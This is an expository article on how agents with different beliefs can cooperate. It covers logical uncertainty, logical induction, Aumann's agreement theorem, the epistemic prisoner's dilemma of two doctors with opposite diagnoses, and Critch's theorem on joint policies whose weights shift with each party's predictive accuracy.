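# Cooperation between agents with different beliefs: logical uncertainty and the prisoner's dilemma

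## The prisoner's dilemma, beliefs and logical uncertainty

Cooperation between agents with different beliefs is a topic in game theory and decision theory. Two doctors may disagree about which disease is spreading, and two computer programs may disagree about a digit of pi that neither has computed. Both parties can still gain if each makes concessions, but each has a reason to accept the other's concession without making one. This is the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, which game theorists have used since the 1950s as a simple model of how cooperation fails between rational players. Disagreement makes the problem harder because the players must base their choices on different probabilities. When the disputed fact is mathematical, standard probability theory cannot represent their uncertainty at all.

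### The game

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players, Alice and Bob, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without first seeing the other's choice. The table gives Alice's payoff, then Bob's. A payoff measures how much a player values an outcome.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Bob defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better for her whatever Bob does, so it is her dominant strategy, and the same holds for Bob. They therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Promising beforehand to cooperate does not help, because a player who expects the other to keep their promise gains 2 by breaking their own. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, says this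 conclusion holds only if the players are opaque to each other, meaning that neither can inspect how the other decides.

An agent's credence in a statement is the probability she assigns to it, and her prior is the set of probabilities she assigns before the evidence or computation under discussion. The expected payoff of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by her credence that it will occur. Her best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff given her beliefs about the other agents.

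Suppose Alice has credence p that Bob will cooperate. Her expected payoff is 3p if she cooperates and 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p if she defects. Defecting is better by 1 + p, so it is her best response to any belief about Bob, provided she treats his choice as fixed while she varies her own. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies.

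### Uncertainty about mathematics

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes empirical from logical uncertainty using the example of a computer whose program Alice knows but whose output she has not seen. If the input depends on a coin toss she did not watch, her uncertainty is empirical, and thinking cannot tell her how the coin landed. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and she has not done the calculation, her uncertainty is logical. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement that mathematics or computation already settles but that the agent has not worked out, so thinking alone can reduce it. Mathematicians have the same kind of uncertainty about any conjecture that has a good deal of evidence but no proof yet.

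The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a more everyday example. He explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3. Such cases puzzle Schwarz because, in a sense, the learner already knew the truth she was ignorant of.

Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of ignorance. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose B is the true statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. In the logician's sense of "implies", any statement implies a true one, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies B. Anyone who obeys the law must then be at least as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. By the same argument, every mathematical truth has a probability of 1 and every mathematical falsehood a probability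 of 0, so the theory does not allow a credence of one in ten that the digit is a 7.

The usual defence of the laws of probability makes the problem worse. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that an agent whose credences break these laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Garrabrant and colleagues repeat the philosopher Ellery Eells's objection that a bookmaker can run a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense by knowing just one logical fact that the agent does not. An agent would therefore have to know all of mathematics to be safe.

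The statistician Leonard Savage put the complaint in terms of money in 1967. A person betting on a remote digit of pi would need to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage thought that "some departures from theory are inevitable, and some even laudable". Hacking replied that the difficulty was a general one about logical consequence. *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019) responds to the difficulty by altering the betting game so that credences can break the laws of probability to different degrees. In practice, most people would pay a little under ten cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the digit is a 7, without computing the digit, because about a tenth of comparable digits are sevens.

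### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues turn that common sense into a definition by weakening the Dutch book test until a limited reasoner can pass it. They treat the reasoner's current credence in a sentence as the price of a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds proved sentences to a list. A trader is a rule that takes the prices so far and returns orders to buy and sell. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs for day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n. Each day, the trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of true and false to sentences that fits the list so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the prover reached that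 sentence, gain 50 cents daily at no further risk. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that one exists for every such theorem prover.

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind, and derive ten of them from computability and resistance to exploitation. If late digits of pi are hard to predict, the credence that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10 percent as n grows. If an efficient rule generates a series of theorems, the reasoner's credences in them approach 1, often long before the prover reaches each theorem. Levine points out that this is useful in games, because an agent facing an unfamiliar program can hold a graded credence in "the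 opponent cooperates" while it still lacks a proof. But the guarantees concern the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and early credences may be very inaccurate. The algorithm is also inefficient, and it does not choose actions or decide what to think about next. It is better as an account of sensible mathematical credences than as a tool for a player who must decide soon.

### Why rational agents may go on disagreeing

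One might expect rational players with different credences to reach agreement by discussing them. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a theorem to this effect. If two people have the same prior, and their credences in an event are common knowledge, then those credences are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the credences, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The condition that they have the same prior is called the common prior assumption. It means that all players start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since observed.

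Aumann proved that if Alice and Bob share a prior and their credences in an event are common knowledge, those credences are equal. The proof starts with the most specific event that is common knowledge between them, C. Alice's information divides C into cells, and her credence in the disputed event is the same in every cell because it is common knowledge. Averaging over the cells shows that her credence equals the prior probability of the disputed event given C. The same averaging over Bob's cells shows that his credence equals this probability too, since they share a prior.

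A coin of unknown bias illustrates the process. Alice and Bob both begin by treating every bias as equally likely. Each makes one private toss; hers lands heads and his lands tails. Her credence that the next toss will be heads is now 2/3 and his is 1/3. They then announce these figures. If each knows that the other made only one toss, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, one announcement may not be enough, because 2/3 could come from a single head or from three heads in four tosses. They then revise and announce again, and Aumann's result implies that the exchange continues until the figures match.

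Common knowledge of credences requires more than each person knowing the other's credence. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4 here, and an event that occurs in states 1 and 4. Alice can tell only whether the state is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. Bob can tell only whether it is state 4. In state 1, Alice's credence in the event is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each knows the other's credence. These credences can differ because they are not common knowledge. Bob cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 Alice would not know whether his credence was 1/3 or 1.

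The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's results in *The Complexity of Agreement* count against his initial conjecture that limits on time and computation are the fundamental reason for disagreement. He showed that two agents with a common prior need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to agree within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, however much each of them knows. He also showed that agents with limited computation can imitate such a conversation convincingly. The computation this takes does not depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which equals a billion when ε and δ are both one tenth. More recently, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gave procedures that run in polynomial time and make no assumptions about the underlying distribution.

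Aaronson's result does not cover disputes about mathematics, however. His agents can call a subroutine that computes the disputed quantity in any given state of the world, so if the quantity is a digit of pi, one call settles the dispute. Aumann's framework does not cover these disputes either, because a digit of pi is the same in every possible state and so has a probability of 0 or 1 from the start. Two agents who have each spent an hour on a hard calculation, using different methods, can fall outside both theorems. The economist Robin Hanson came closer to their situation in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?* (2003), which considers agents who would like to reason perfectly from a common prior but lack the computing power. If they agree that their estimates pass certain easy consistency checks, they can agree to disagree about a quantity only if they also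 agree to disagree about an average error, which does not depend on the state of the world. Their disagreement is fundamentally about who calculates badly, so pooling observations will not settle it.

Agents with different priors can continue to disagree even if they calculate perfectly. Suppose Alice starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a coin favours heads rather than tails, and Bob with odds of 1 to 9. Together they watch a run of tosses that is three times as likely if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails. Alice's odds become 27 to 1, a credence of about 96 percent, and Bob's become 1 to 3, a credence of 25 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and each knows how the other reached their figure. Aumann's theorem does not require their credences to move closer, because they started with different priors.

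Whether rational agents can have different priors is disputed. John Harsanyi, a founder of the theory of games with incomplete information, held that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Tyler Cowen and Hanson, in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, conclude from a review of the literature that honest truth-seekers with common priors should not knowingly disagree. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, showed that ideal reasoners who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. Aumann remarked that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily about probabilities, which might count against Harsanyi's view, but he thought this evidence inconclusive because such people may suspect each other of systematic bias.

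Even if Harsanyi is right about ideal reasoners, real ones may lack the time to reach agreement. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi 2025) drops the assumption of a common prior, which Nayebi thinks is unlikely to hold between a person and an AI system, or even between two people. Two agents can still agree with high probability, but his bound on the number of messages is on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts give more than a billion states. A player who must act soon will often face someone whose credences differ from hers, and both will know it.

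### Playing against a copy

The earlier calculation, in which defection was better by 1 + p, held Bob's choice fixed. If Bob is instead an exact copy of Alice, running the same decision procedure on the same information in another room, he will choose whatever she chooses.

Under causal reasoning, Alice judges an action only by what it causes, holding the other player's choice fixed. Her choice has no effect on what happens in the other room, so the calculation stands and she defects. Under evidential reasoning, she judges an action by what is likely given that she takes it, including what it indicates about similar agents. She can expect 3 if she cooperates, because the copy has almost certainly cooperated too, and 1 if she defects, so she cooperates. Cooperation can still be better when the resemblance is imperfect. If she has credence q that the other player's choice will match hers, whichever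 she makes, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better when q exceeds 5/7, or about 71 percent.

Two causal reasoners in this position get 1 each and two evidential reasoners get 3 each, which is the main attraction of the evidential view. The standard objection concerns cases in which an action is a sign of something bad that it does not cause. In one example, a gene both causes cancer and inclines people to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. It seems that an evidential reasoner should not smoke, even though abstaining would protect nobody. Defenders of the evidential view answer that an agent who has noticed her inclination to smoke already has evidence that she carries the gene, and that smoking adds no more. This answer is harder to apply to the copy case, because the copy's choice is the output of a computation that Alice is still running.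 If both players are deterministic programs, her uncertainty about that choice is logical uncertainty, the same kind as uncertainty about a digit of pi.

A related dispute concerns when an agent should evaluate her options. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from an earlier prior, even after she learns which situation she is in. A policy is a plan that assigns an action to every situation she might face.

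*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* describes the usual example. A being called Omega, whose predictions the agent can trust, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks her for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid after tails. Once she knows the coin landed tails, paying just loses her $100. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100) and the policy of refusing has an expected value of zero, so an updateless agent pays. The article then replaces the coin toss with the question of whether the 10,000th digit of pi is even. To reason the same way, the agent needs an earlier prior that gave each answer a probability of about one half. An agent who can compute the digit instantly may never have had such a prior.

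## How a disagreement about a fact becomes a prisoner's dilemma

The players in most prisoner's dilemmas want different things. *The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma* (MBlume, 2009) describes a dilemma between two people who want the same thing and disagree only about a fact. MBlume is a user name on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, whose readers argued at length over what the two people should do.

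### The two doctors

An epidemic has struck a village that has two doctors and no drugs. Alice has tested many patients and is 99 percent sure the disease is malaria. Bob is 99 percent sure it is bird flu. Both want to save as many villagers as possible. A specialist they trust completely knows which of the two it is, but he will tell them only after each has chosen a drug in a separate room. Alice can choose 5,000 doses of the malaria drug or 10,000 doses of the bird flu drug. Bob can choose 5,000 doses of the bird flu drug or 10,000 doses of the malaria drug. Each drug is useless against the other disease.

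A doctor cooperates by taking the larger quantity of the drug he or she believes is worthless, and defects by taking the smaller quantity of the drug he or she trusts. The village ends up with the following stock.

| | Malaria drug | Bird flu drug |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Both defect | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Alice defects, Bob cooperates | 15,000 | 0 |
| Alice cooperates, Bob defects | 0 | 15,000 |

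Let p be the probability Alice assigns to her own diagnosis. The number of useful doses she expects depends on p only when all the drugs are the same kind.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 10,000 | 15,000(1 − p) |
| Alice defects | 15,000p | 5,000 |

Defecting is better for Alice when p is more than 2/3, whether Bob cooperates or defects. If Bob cooperates, the expected number of useful doses is 15,000p if she defects and 10,000 if she cooperates. If Bob defects, it is 5,000 if she defects and 15,000(1 − p) if she cooperates. The threshold is the same in both cases because the doctors' doses add up. Whatever Bob does, Alice contributes an expected 5,000p useful doses by defecting and 10,000(1 − p) by cooperating. When p is 99 percent, these figures are 4,950 and 100, so defecting gains her 4,850 expected doses.

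When p is above 2/3, Alice's four payoffs have the same order as 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the standard game. At 99 percent, they are 14,850 for defecting alone, 10,000 for mutual cooperation, 5,000 for mutual defection and 150 for cooperating alone. The same calculation applies to Bob and his credence in bird flu. The doctors therefore face a prisoner's dilemma only if each is more than two-thirds sure of a diagnosis that the other rejects. If Bob were only 60 percent sure of bird flu, he would take the malaria drug by preference, not as a concession, because 10,000 doses with a 40 percent chance of working are worth more than 5,000 with a 60 percent chance.

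The threshold depends on the exchange rate. If the specialist offered k doses of the distrusted drug for each dose of the trusted one, defecting would be better only when p exceeded k/(k + 1). At ten to one the threshold is about 91 percent. At ninety-nine to one it is 99 percent, and Alice would be indifferent. A high enough rate therefore removes the dilemma even if nobody changes their mind about the disease.

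### A gain that does not depend on who is right

Whether the disease is malaria or bird flu, mutual cooperation gives the village 10,000 useful doses and mutual defection gives it 5,000. Alice and Bob can therefore agree that mutual cooperation is better even if they agree on nothing about the disease, and so can an onlooker with no medical opinion. A bet between Alice and Bob would be different, because both might expect to profit but one would have to lose.

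But mutual cooperation is not the best outcome in either case. If the disease is malaria, the village does best when Alice defects and Bob cooperates, and Bob will be as glad of the 15,000 doses as she is. A reader of MBlume's sequel, *The true epistemic prisoner's dilemma*, pointed out that this differs greatly from the standard game, in which a player who defects against a cooperator gains at the cooperator's expense. Here, a doctor who defects and is right helps everyone. Each doctor believes the village would do best if they defected and the other cooperated.

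The figures also assume that the village has enough patients to use the drugs. Another reader pointed out that with fewer than 5,000 patients, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each provide enough doses for everyone, and that the full dilemma needs more than 10,000 patients. Between these numbers, the game is different. With 8,000 patients and a credence of 99 percent, Alice expects to save 8,000 if both cooperate, but only 7,920 if she defects while Bob cooperates, because there are no patients left for the extra malaria doses and she has given up her insurance against being wrong. If Bob defects, she expects to save 5,000 by defecting and 80 by cooperating. Each doctor now does best by matching the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. To cooperate, the doctors must trust each other's intentions, but neither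 has to act against his or her own expectations.

### Pooling the evidence first

MBlume thought the doctors had no excuse for still disagreeing when they reached the specialist's office. In MBlume's view, they should compare their evidence and settle on a shared credence. If the odds then favour one disease by more than 2 to 1, they should take 15,000 doses of the drug for it, and otherwise 10,000 doses of each drug. The 2 to 1 threshold is correct. If r is their shared credence in the more likely disease, taking only the drug for that disease has an expected value of 15,000r, while splitting guarantees 10,000, so taking one drug is better when r exceeds 2/3.

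Suppose the doctors began with even odds and ran independent tests. Alice's tests favour malaria by 99 to 1 and Bob's favour bird flu by 9 to 1. Together the results favour malaria by 11 to 1, so both doctors should take the malaria drug, for an expected 13,750 useful doses. If Bob's tests had favoured bird flu by 99 to 1, the results would have cancelled out, leaving even odds, and 10,000 of each drug would have been best. The prisoner's dilemma would then disappear, because a doctor would contribute 5,000 expected doses by cooperating and only 2,500 by defecting. One reader thought the dilemma would survive with the payoffs halved.

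Pooling is plainly the best course where the doctors can manage it, but a low opinion of each other's competence may prevent them. MBlume assumed that at least one of them must be reasoning badly, but the doctors may not meet the conditions of Aumann's theorem. A commenter on *The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma* constructed a case in which both reason well. Alice has good evidence that makes malaria 99.5 percent likely and, by bad luck, equally strong evidence that Bob is incompetent. She reckons that an incompetent doctor would arrive at Bob's diagnosis one time in ten whatever the disease, while a competent one would do so 99 percent of the time if it were bird flu and one time in a thousand if it were malaria. When she hears his diagnosis, she compares these possibilities:

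| | Before hearing Bob | Chance of Bob's diagnosis | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria, Bob incompetent | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| Malaria, Bob competent | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| Bird flu, Bob incompetent | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Bird flu, Bob competent | 0.000025 | 0.99 | 0.000025 |

The first product makes up about 99.5 percent of the total, so Bob's disagreement hardly changes Alice's credence in malaria. Bob, equally unlucky, does the same calculation about her. Another reader replied that Alice and Bob could show each other this evidence too, and would then have the same information. That is right in principle, but Alice would have to accept evidence of her own incompetence from someone she has good reason to think incompetent, and do so before the specialist calls them in.

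Different priors are a further obstacle, though Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that they should not be a permanent one. People get their priors from their genes and upbringing, and anyone who had grown up in another person's circumstances would have that person's priors. Tomasik thinks that unless there is a reason to trust one brain over the other, both people should recognise this symmetry and merge their priors, as Hanson's work on the origins of priors suggests. He concedes that full convergence takes more computation than two people have, and that many people do not accept that they ought to converge. Both problems apply to the doctors. His argument gives them a reason to be less confident, but it does not give them a procedure they could finish before they have to choose.

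Compromise between beliefs can itself be a prisoner's dilemma. Zollman (2019), in *The theory of games as a tool for the social epistemologist*, considers two friends who disagree about whether a novelist will ever finish a series. One has a credence of 0.1 and the other 0.75, and they have run out of arguments. Each cares equally about the accuracy of their own belief and their friend's. Zollman measures accuracy with the Brier score, which penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). Someone whose credence is c expects a different credence c′ to receive a penalty (c′ − c)² larger than their own.

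Suppose Alice is the friend at 0.1, Bob is the friend at 0.75, and the proposed compromise is the midpoint, 0.425. Alice expects the following extra costs, summed over both friends.

| | Bob moves to 0.425 | Bob stays at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice moves to 0.425 | 0.211 | 0.528 |
| Alice stays at 0.1 | 0.106 | 0.423 |

Alice would rather they both moved than both stayed, but whatever Bob does, she expects better results for the two of them if she stays. Bob's table is the mirror image. The four costs are always in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4 to 5, however small the disagreement, so there is no threshold like the doctors' 2/3. Even if Alice and Bob agreed to compromise, they would have to bargain over where to meet. Both prefer any shared credence between about 0.29 and 0.56 to no compromise, but each would like one nearer their own. The result depends on how one measures accuracy. Zollman shows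 that under a rule that adds a large penalty for being on the wrong side of one half, a person with a credence of 0.75 would rather stay there than meet someone at 0.25 in the middle.

Pooling beliefs does not always avoid the dilemma. Two people who show each other their tests can both learn something without either making a concession. But if they have nothing left to show and split the difference between their credences, each adopts a credence they consider less accurate in return for the other doing the same.

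### Treating it as an ordinary dilemma

MBlume proposed that rational agents should treat the doctors' problem just as they treat any prisoner's dilemma. One reader agreed, because it does not matter how the players came to rank the outcomes. This is right about the structure of the game, since the dominance argument uses only the payoffs. But it does not settle what players should do in an ordinary dilemma, where causal and evidential reasoners can disagree. *Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma*, an entry in LessWrong's reference guide, gives the standard result that both doctors defect unless each takes the other's beliefs into account or they know that their choices are correlated.

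As in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a binding contract made beforehand would solve the problem. Each doctor would sign a commitment to cooperate on condition that the other did, because each expects 10,000 useful doses from the deal and 5,000 without it. Taking the larger packages and then trading them, as some readers suggested, would not help, because all the drugs go to the same village.

Repetition might help too. One reader said he would talk Bob into cooperating and then defect in a single game, but would cooperate if there were three. His reason was that three rounds of mutual cooperation yield 30,000 doses, while one successful betrayal followed by two rounds of mutual defection yields 25,000. LessWrong's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out the standard objection that players who know which round is the last have no reason to cooperate in it, and therefore none in the round before, and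 so on back to the first. The specialist could also end the disagreement after one round by announcing the diagnosis.

Arrangements like this are rare outside the village, although many public disputes are at least partly about facts. Tomasik gives the example of whether gun control reduces violent crime. He quotes a 2008 proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord that charities for and against gun control redirect some of the spending that would cancel out to a cause both support. If the two campaigns do offset each other, both sides gain, whichever is right about crime. Tomasik suggests several reasons why nothing like this has caught on, including that each side may overestimate how much a dollar of its own campaigning achieves.

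### Defecting because one is right

Several readers would have taken the 5,000 doses. When another reader asked one of them what he would do if he turned out to be wrong, he compared the risk to a meteor hitting his house. He argued that it would be silly to regret having stayed at home, because people can act only on the information they have. If Alice's credence is still 99 percent after she has allowed for everything, including Bob's opinion, then the payoff table supports his choice, at least under causal reasoning.

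The weak point in the example is the doctors' 99 percent confidence. When two doctors are each 99 percent sure of opposite diagnoses, at most one is right, so over many such disputes at most half of the confident diagnoses can be correct. Alice needs a reason other than her confidence to think she is right, because Bob is just as confident. Careful testing could be such a reason if Bob had tested nobody. MBlume's story suggests something similar, since its narrator is a skilled diagnostician and describes the colleague as a fool. If that description is accurate, Alice can reasonably keep her credence above 2/3. But if colleagues who disagree just tend to see each other this way, she should lower it, perhaps enough to make the dilemma disappear.

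Zollman doubts that people in this position have any duty to cooperate, for a reason that does not arise in the usual story of two prisoners. Someone who refuses to compromise is doing what she believes is best for both people. One might accuse her of hubris or paternalism, but not of selfishness. This is a fair defence of her motives, but if both doctors act this way, the village still gets only half the drugs it could have had.

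MBlume suspected that readers found it easy to say the doctors should cooperate because they could see the symmetry from outside. *The true epistemic prisoner's dilemma*, posted the next day, was meant to make this harder. An atheist and a young-Earth creationist must choose in separate rooms how a powerful being will protect parts of the globe from a meteor. In one reader's figures, the atheist can save a billion people if the Earth is old or two billion if it is young, and the creationist has the reverse choice. MBlume hoped the atheist would weep at the creationist's ignorance and then cooperate.

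Many readers refused to cooperate. One asked why MBlume would want him to let a billion people die. His objection is that the atheist's credence is justifiably close to 1, which is much easier to maintain about the age of the Earth than about a disputed diagnosis. But this shows only that the atheist faces a real dilemma, since a lower credence would have removed it. Another reader argued that anyone who reasoned badly enough to be a creationist would also choose badly in the dilemma, for reasons unrelated to what the atheist was likely to do, so cooperating with him could achieve nothing. If the two players' choices are unrelated, even an evidential reasoner would defect, because her own cooperation would not be evidence that the creationist would cooperate.

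### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

The remaining case for cooperation starts from the fact that two prisoners who are copies of each other have the same beliefs and way of deciding, and differ only in whose sentence each cares about. Suppose Alice had to choose an action for one of them before learning which of the two she would be. Her expected payoff would be the average of the two players' payoffs. With the standard figures, cooperating raises that average from 2.5 to 3 if the other player cooperates, and from 1 to 2.5 if the other player defects. Behind this veil of ignorance about her own interests, she does better by cooperating whatever the other player does.

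The doctors share values but differ in beliefs, so their veil of ignorance hides the evidence. Suppose Alice must decide what a doctor should do before she sees her test results, knowing only that two equally good doctors will become confident of opposite diagnoses. Each doctor's preferred drug then has an even chance of being the useful one. A doctor contributes 5,000 expected useful doses by cooperating and 2,500 by defecting, so cooperating is again better whatever the other does. The village gets 10,000 useful doses if both cooperate and 5,000 if both defect. An updateless agent would adopt the rule of cooperating and keep to it after seeing her test results.

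A comment on *Epistemic Trade* (2021), an essay about people who cannot settle a disagreement, applies similar reasoning to the essay's example from the Covid pandemic. One person thinks the virus spreads mainly through the air but finds masks a great burden. Another thinks it spreads mainly on surfaces but finds constant handwashing a burden. They respect each other's judgement equally, and the essay recommends that they swap, each taking the precaution the other believes in. The commenter preferred that each treat the two theories as equally likely, since each could easily have had the other's information. Both methods lead to the same behaviour here.

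One objection is that Alice is not behind a veil. She has seen her tests, and ignoring evidence is usually a mistake. But she has also learned that Bob disagrees. If he differs from her only in the tests he has seen, and his tests were as good as hers, his confidence should cancel hers and bring her to even odds without the veil. The veil makes a difference when she cannot complete that reasoning, either because she has no time to work out how much weight his confidence deserves or because they started from different priors. If their priors differed, she also has to explain why she should now act on a viewpoint that neither of them ever held.

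The argument works best when Alice can separate what she and Bob disagree about from the way they both decide. She can then say clearly what she would have done if she had seen his results. This is harder if they process evidence differently. Suppose Alice is a Bayesian, who assigns probabilities to hypotheses, and Bob is a frequentist, who assigns them only to the outcomes of repeatable procedures. It is not clear that Alice's decision implies anything about how she would have decided as a frequentist. The same difficulty arises between an updateless agent and one who always acts on her latest information, or between people with different ideas of fairness. Decision theorists have proposed calling dilemmas between such agents "meta-agentic", and most of these dilemmas have no accepted solution.

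The atheist and the creationist may be such a pair. They can look at the same rocks and read the same scripture, but they disagree about which counts as evidence. To step behind a veil, the atheist would have to forget which method she uses and then judge how likely each is to be correct, but she needs some method to make that judgement. If she gives her own method more than a 2/3 chance of being right about the age of the Earth, she does better to defect even from behind the veil, unless she thinks the creationist's choice will follow hers. Tomasik makes a similar exception in his argument for merging priors. He holds that when one of two people's brains has a serious malfunction, both people should give more weight to the healthy brain. The atheist and the creationist may each believe that this exception applies to the other.

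## Joint policies for parties who hold different beliefs

A binding contract would let the two doctors cooperate without first agreeing about the disease. Parties who can bind themselves may do better still if their contract depends on what they observe later. Suppose Alice and Bob let a machine act for both of them. They want different things, have different beliefs, and have given up trying to persuade each other. They must agree on the machine's policy before they switch it on.

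A joint policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another, where each party judges policies by their own payoffs and credences. Harsanyi proved that when the parties share their beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs with fixed weights, such as counting Alice's payoff twice as heavily as Bob's. Critch (2017) showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that when beliefs differ, the weights generally have to change.

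### How the weights change

Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal policy does two things. It estimates each party's expected payoff using that party's own beliefs, and it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine then observed. If the starting weights are w_A and w_B, and o stands for everything observed so far, the policy chooses the action a that maximises

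w_A · P_A(o) · E_A[U_A | o, a] + w_B · P_B(o) · E_B[U_B | o, a].

P_A(o) is the probability Alice assigned in advance to those observations, given the machine's actions. E_A[U_A | o, a] is the payoff she would expect from the action after seeing them. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, gave a shorter proof of the same theorem and built a simple machine that follows the rule.

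Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and the machine may receive a signal that Alice expects with probability 0.9 and Bob with probability 0.2. If the signal appears, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Only the ratio matters, so we can divide both weights by their total, which gives about 0.82 for Alice and 0.18 for Bob. If the signal does not appear, the same calculation gives Alice about 0.11 and Bob 0.89. If two such signals appeared in a row, and both parties considered them independent, Alice's weight would be about 0.95.

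The requirement to use each party's own beliefs matters even before the machine observes anything. Suppose it must plant one field for Alice and one for Bob, and the signal they disagree about is whether the summer will be wet. If it averaged their credences in a wet summer to 0.55, it would plant a wet-weather crop in both fields. Bob would prefer a dry-weather crop in his own field, and Alice does not care what grows there, so averaging makes Bob worse off by his own estimate without benefiting Alice.

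Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Critch, summarises the result as requiring the machine to favour the preferences of whoever's beliefs were more accurate. "More accurate" here means only that they gave a higher probability to what the machine observed. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, point out that the observation need not otherwise matter to either party. If Alice and Bob disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, a machine that learns the answer will shift influence to whichever of them was right, although neither would base an important decision on it.

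### Why the theorem holds

The proof starts by plotting every possible policy as a point, with the payoff Alice expects on one axis and the payoff Bob expects on the other. The machine can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between two policies, which makes every point on the line between them possible as well. The points therefore fill a convex region, which has no dents in its edge. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper-right edge, and every point on that edge maximises w_A times Alice's expectation plus w_B times Bob's, for some choice of weights.

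Critch then treats those weights as the probabilities of a hidden coin, which lands on Alice's side with probability w_A and on Bob's with probability w_B. Whichever side it lands on, the world works as that person believes and only that person's payoffs count. For an agent who cannot see the coin, the expected payoff of any policy is the weighted sum from the first step, so the Pareto-optimal policies are the ones that are best for this agent. As the agent makes observations, it updates its credences about the coin by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of Alice's side by the probability that Alice gave to the observations. These credences are the shifting weights. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, no observation is evidence about the coin, so the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

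The fictional coin links beliefs about how the world works to a view of what is worth pursuing. Critch suggests that a person who unknowingly combined several outlooks in this way might feel, as the weights shifted, that they were finding the answer to a moral question.

### What each party expects to gain

The standard payoffs show why both parties might want such a policy. Suppose the machine waits for the signal and then plays the prisoner's dilemma for both of them. If Alice's weight is w and Bob's is 1 − w, the weighted value is 5w if she defects while Bob cooperates and 3 if both cooperate. The machine therefore has only Alice defect when w is above 0.6, has only Bob defect when w is below 0.4, and chooses mutual cooperation in between.

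| | Alice's weight | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal appears | 0.82 | 5 | 0 |
| The signal does not appear | 0.11 | 0 | 5 |

Alice expects 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from this policy and Bob expects 0.8 × 5 = 4. Both prefer it to a machine with equal fixed weights and a pooled credence of 0.55, which would always choose mutual cooperation and give them 3 each. Any fixed weights that favour one party enough to change that outcome leave the other with 3 or less. Critch proved the same point with an example in which a robot can split a cake between Alice and Bob or give it all to one of them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will look red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. Each expects 27 if the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, and no fixed weights can achieve that for both.

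Whenever the parties disagree about the signal, each also expects to gain influence. By Alice's credences, her average weight after the signal is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.11, or about 0.75. By Bob's credences, his average weight is also about 0.75. An onlooker who thought each of them equally likely to be right would expect both weights to stay at 0.5 on average.

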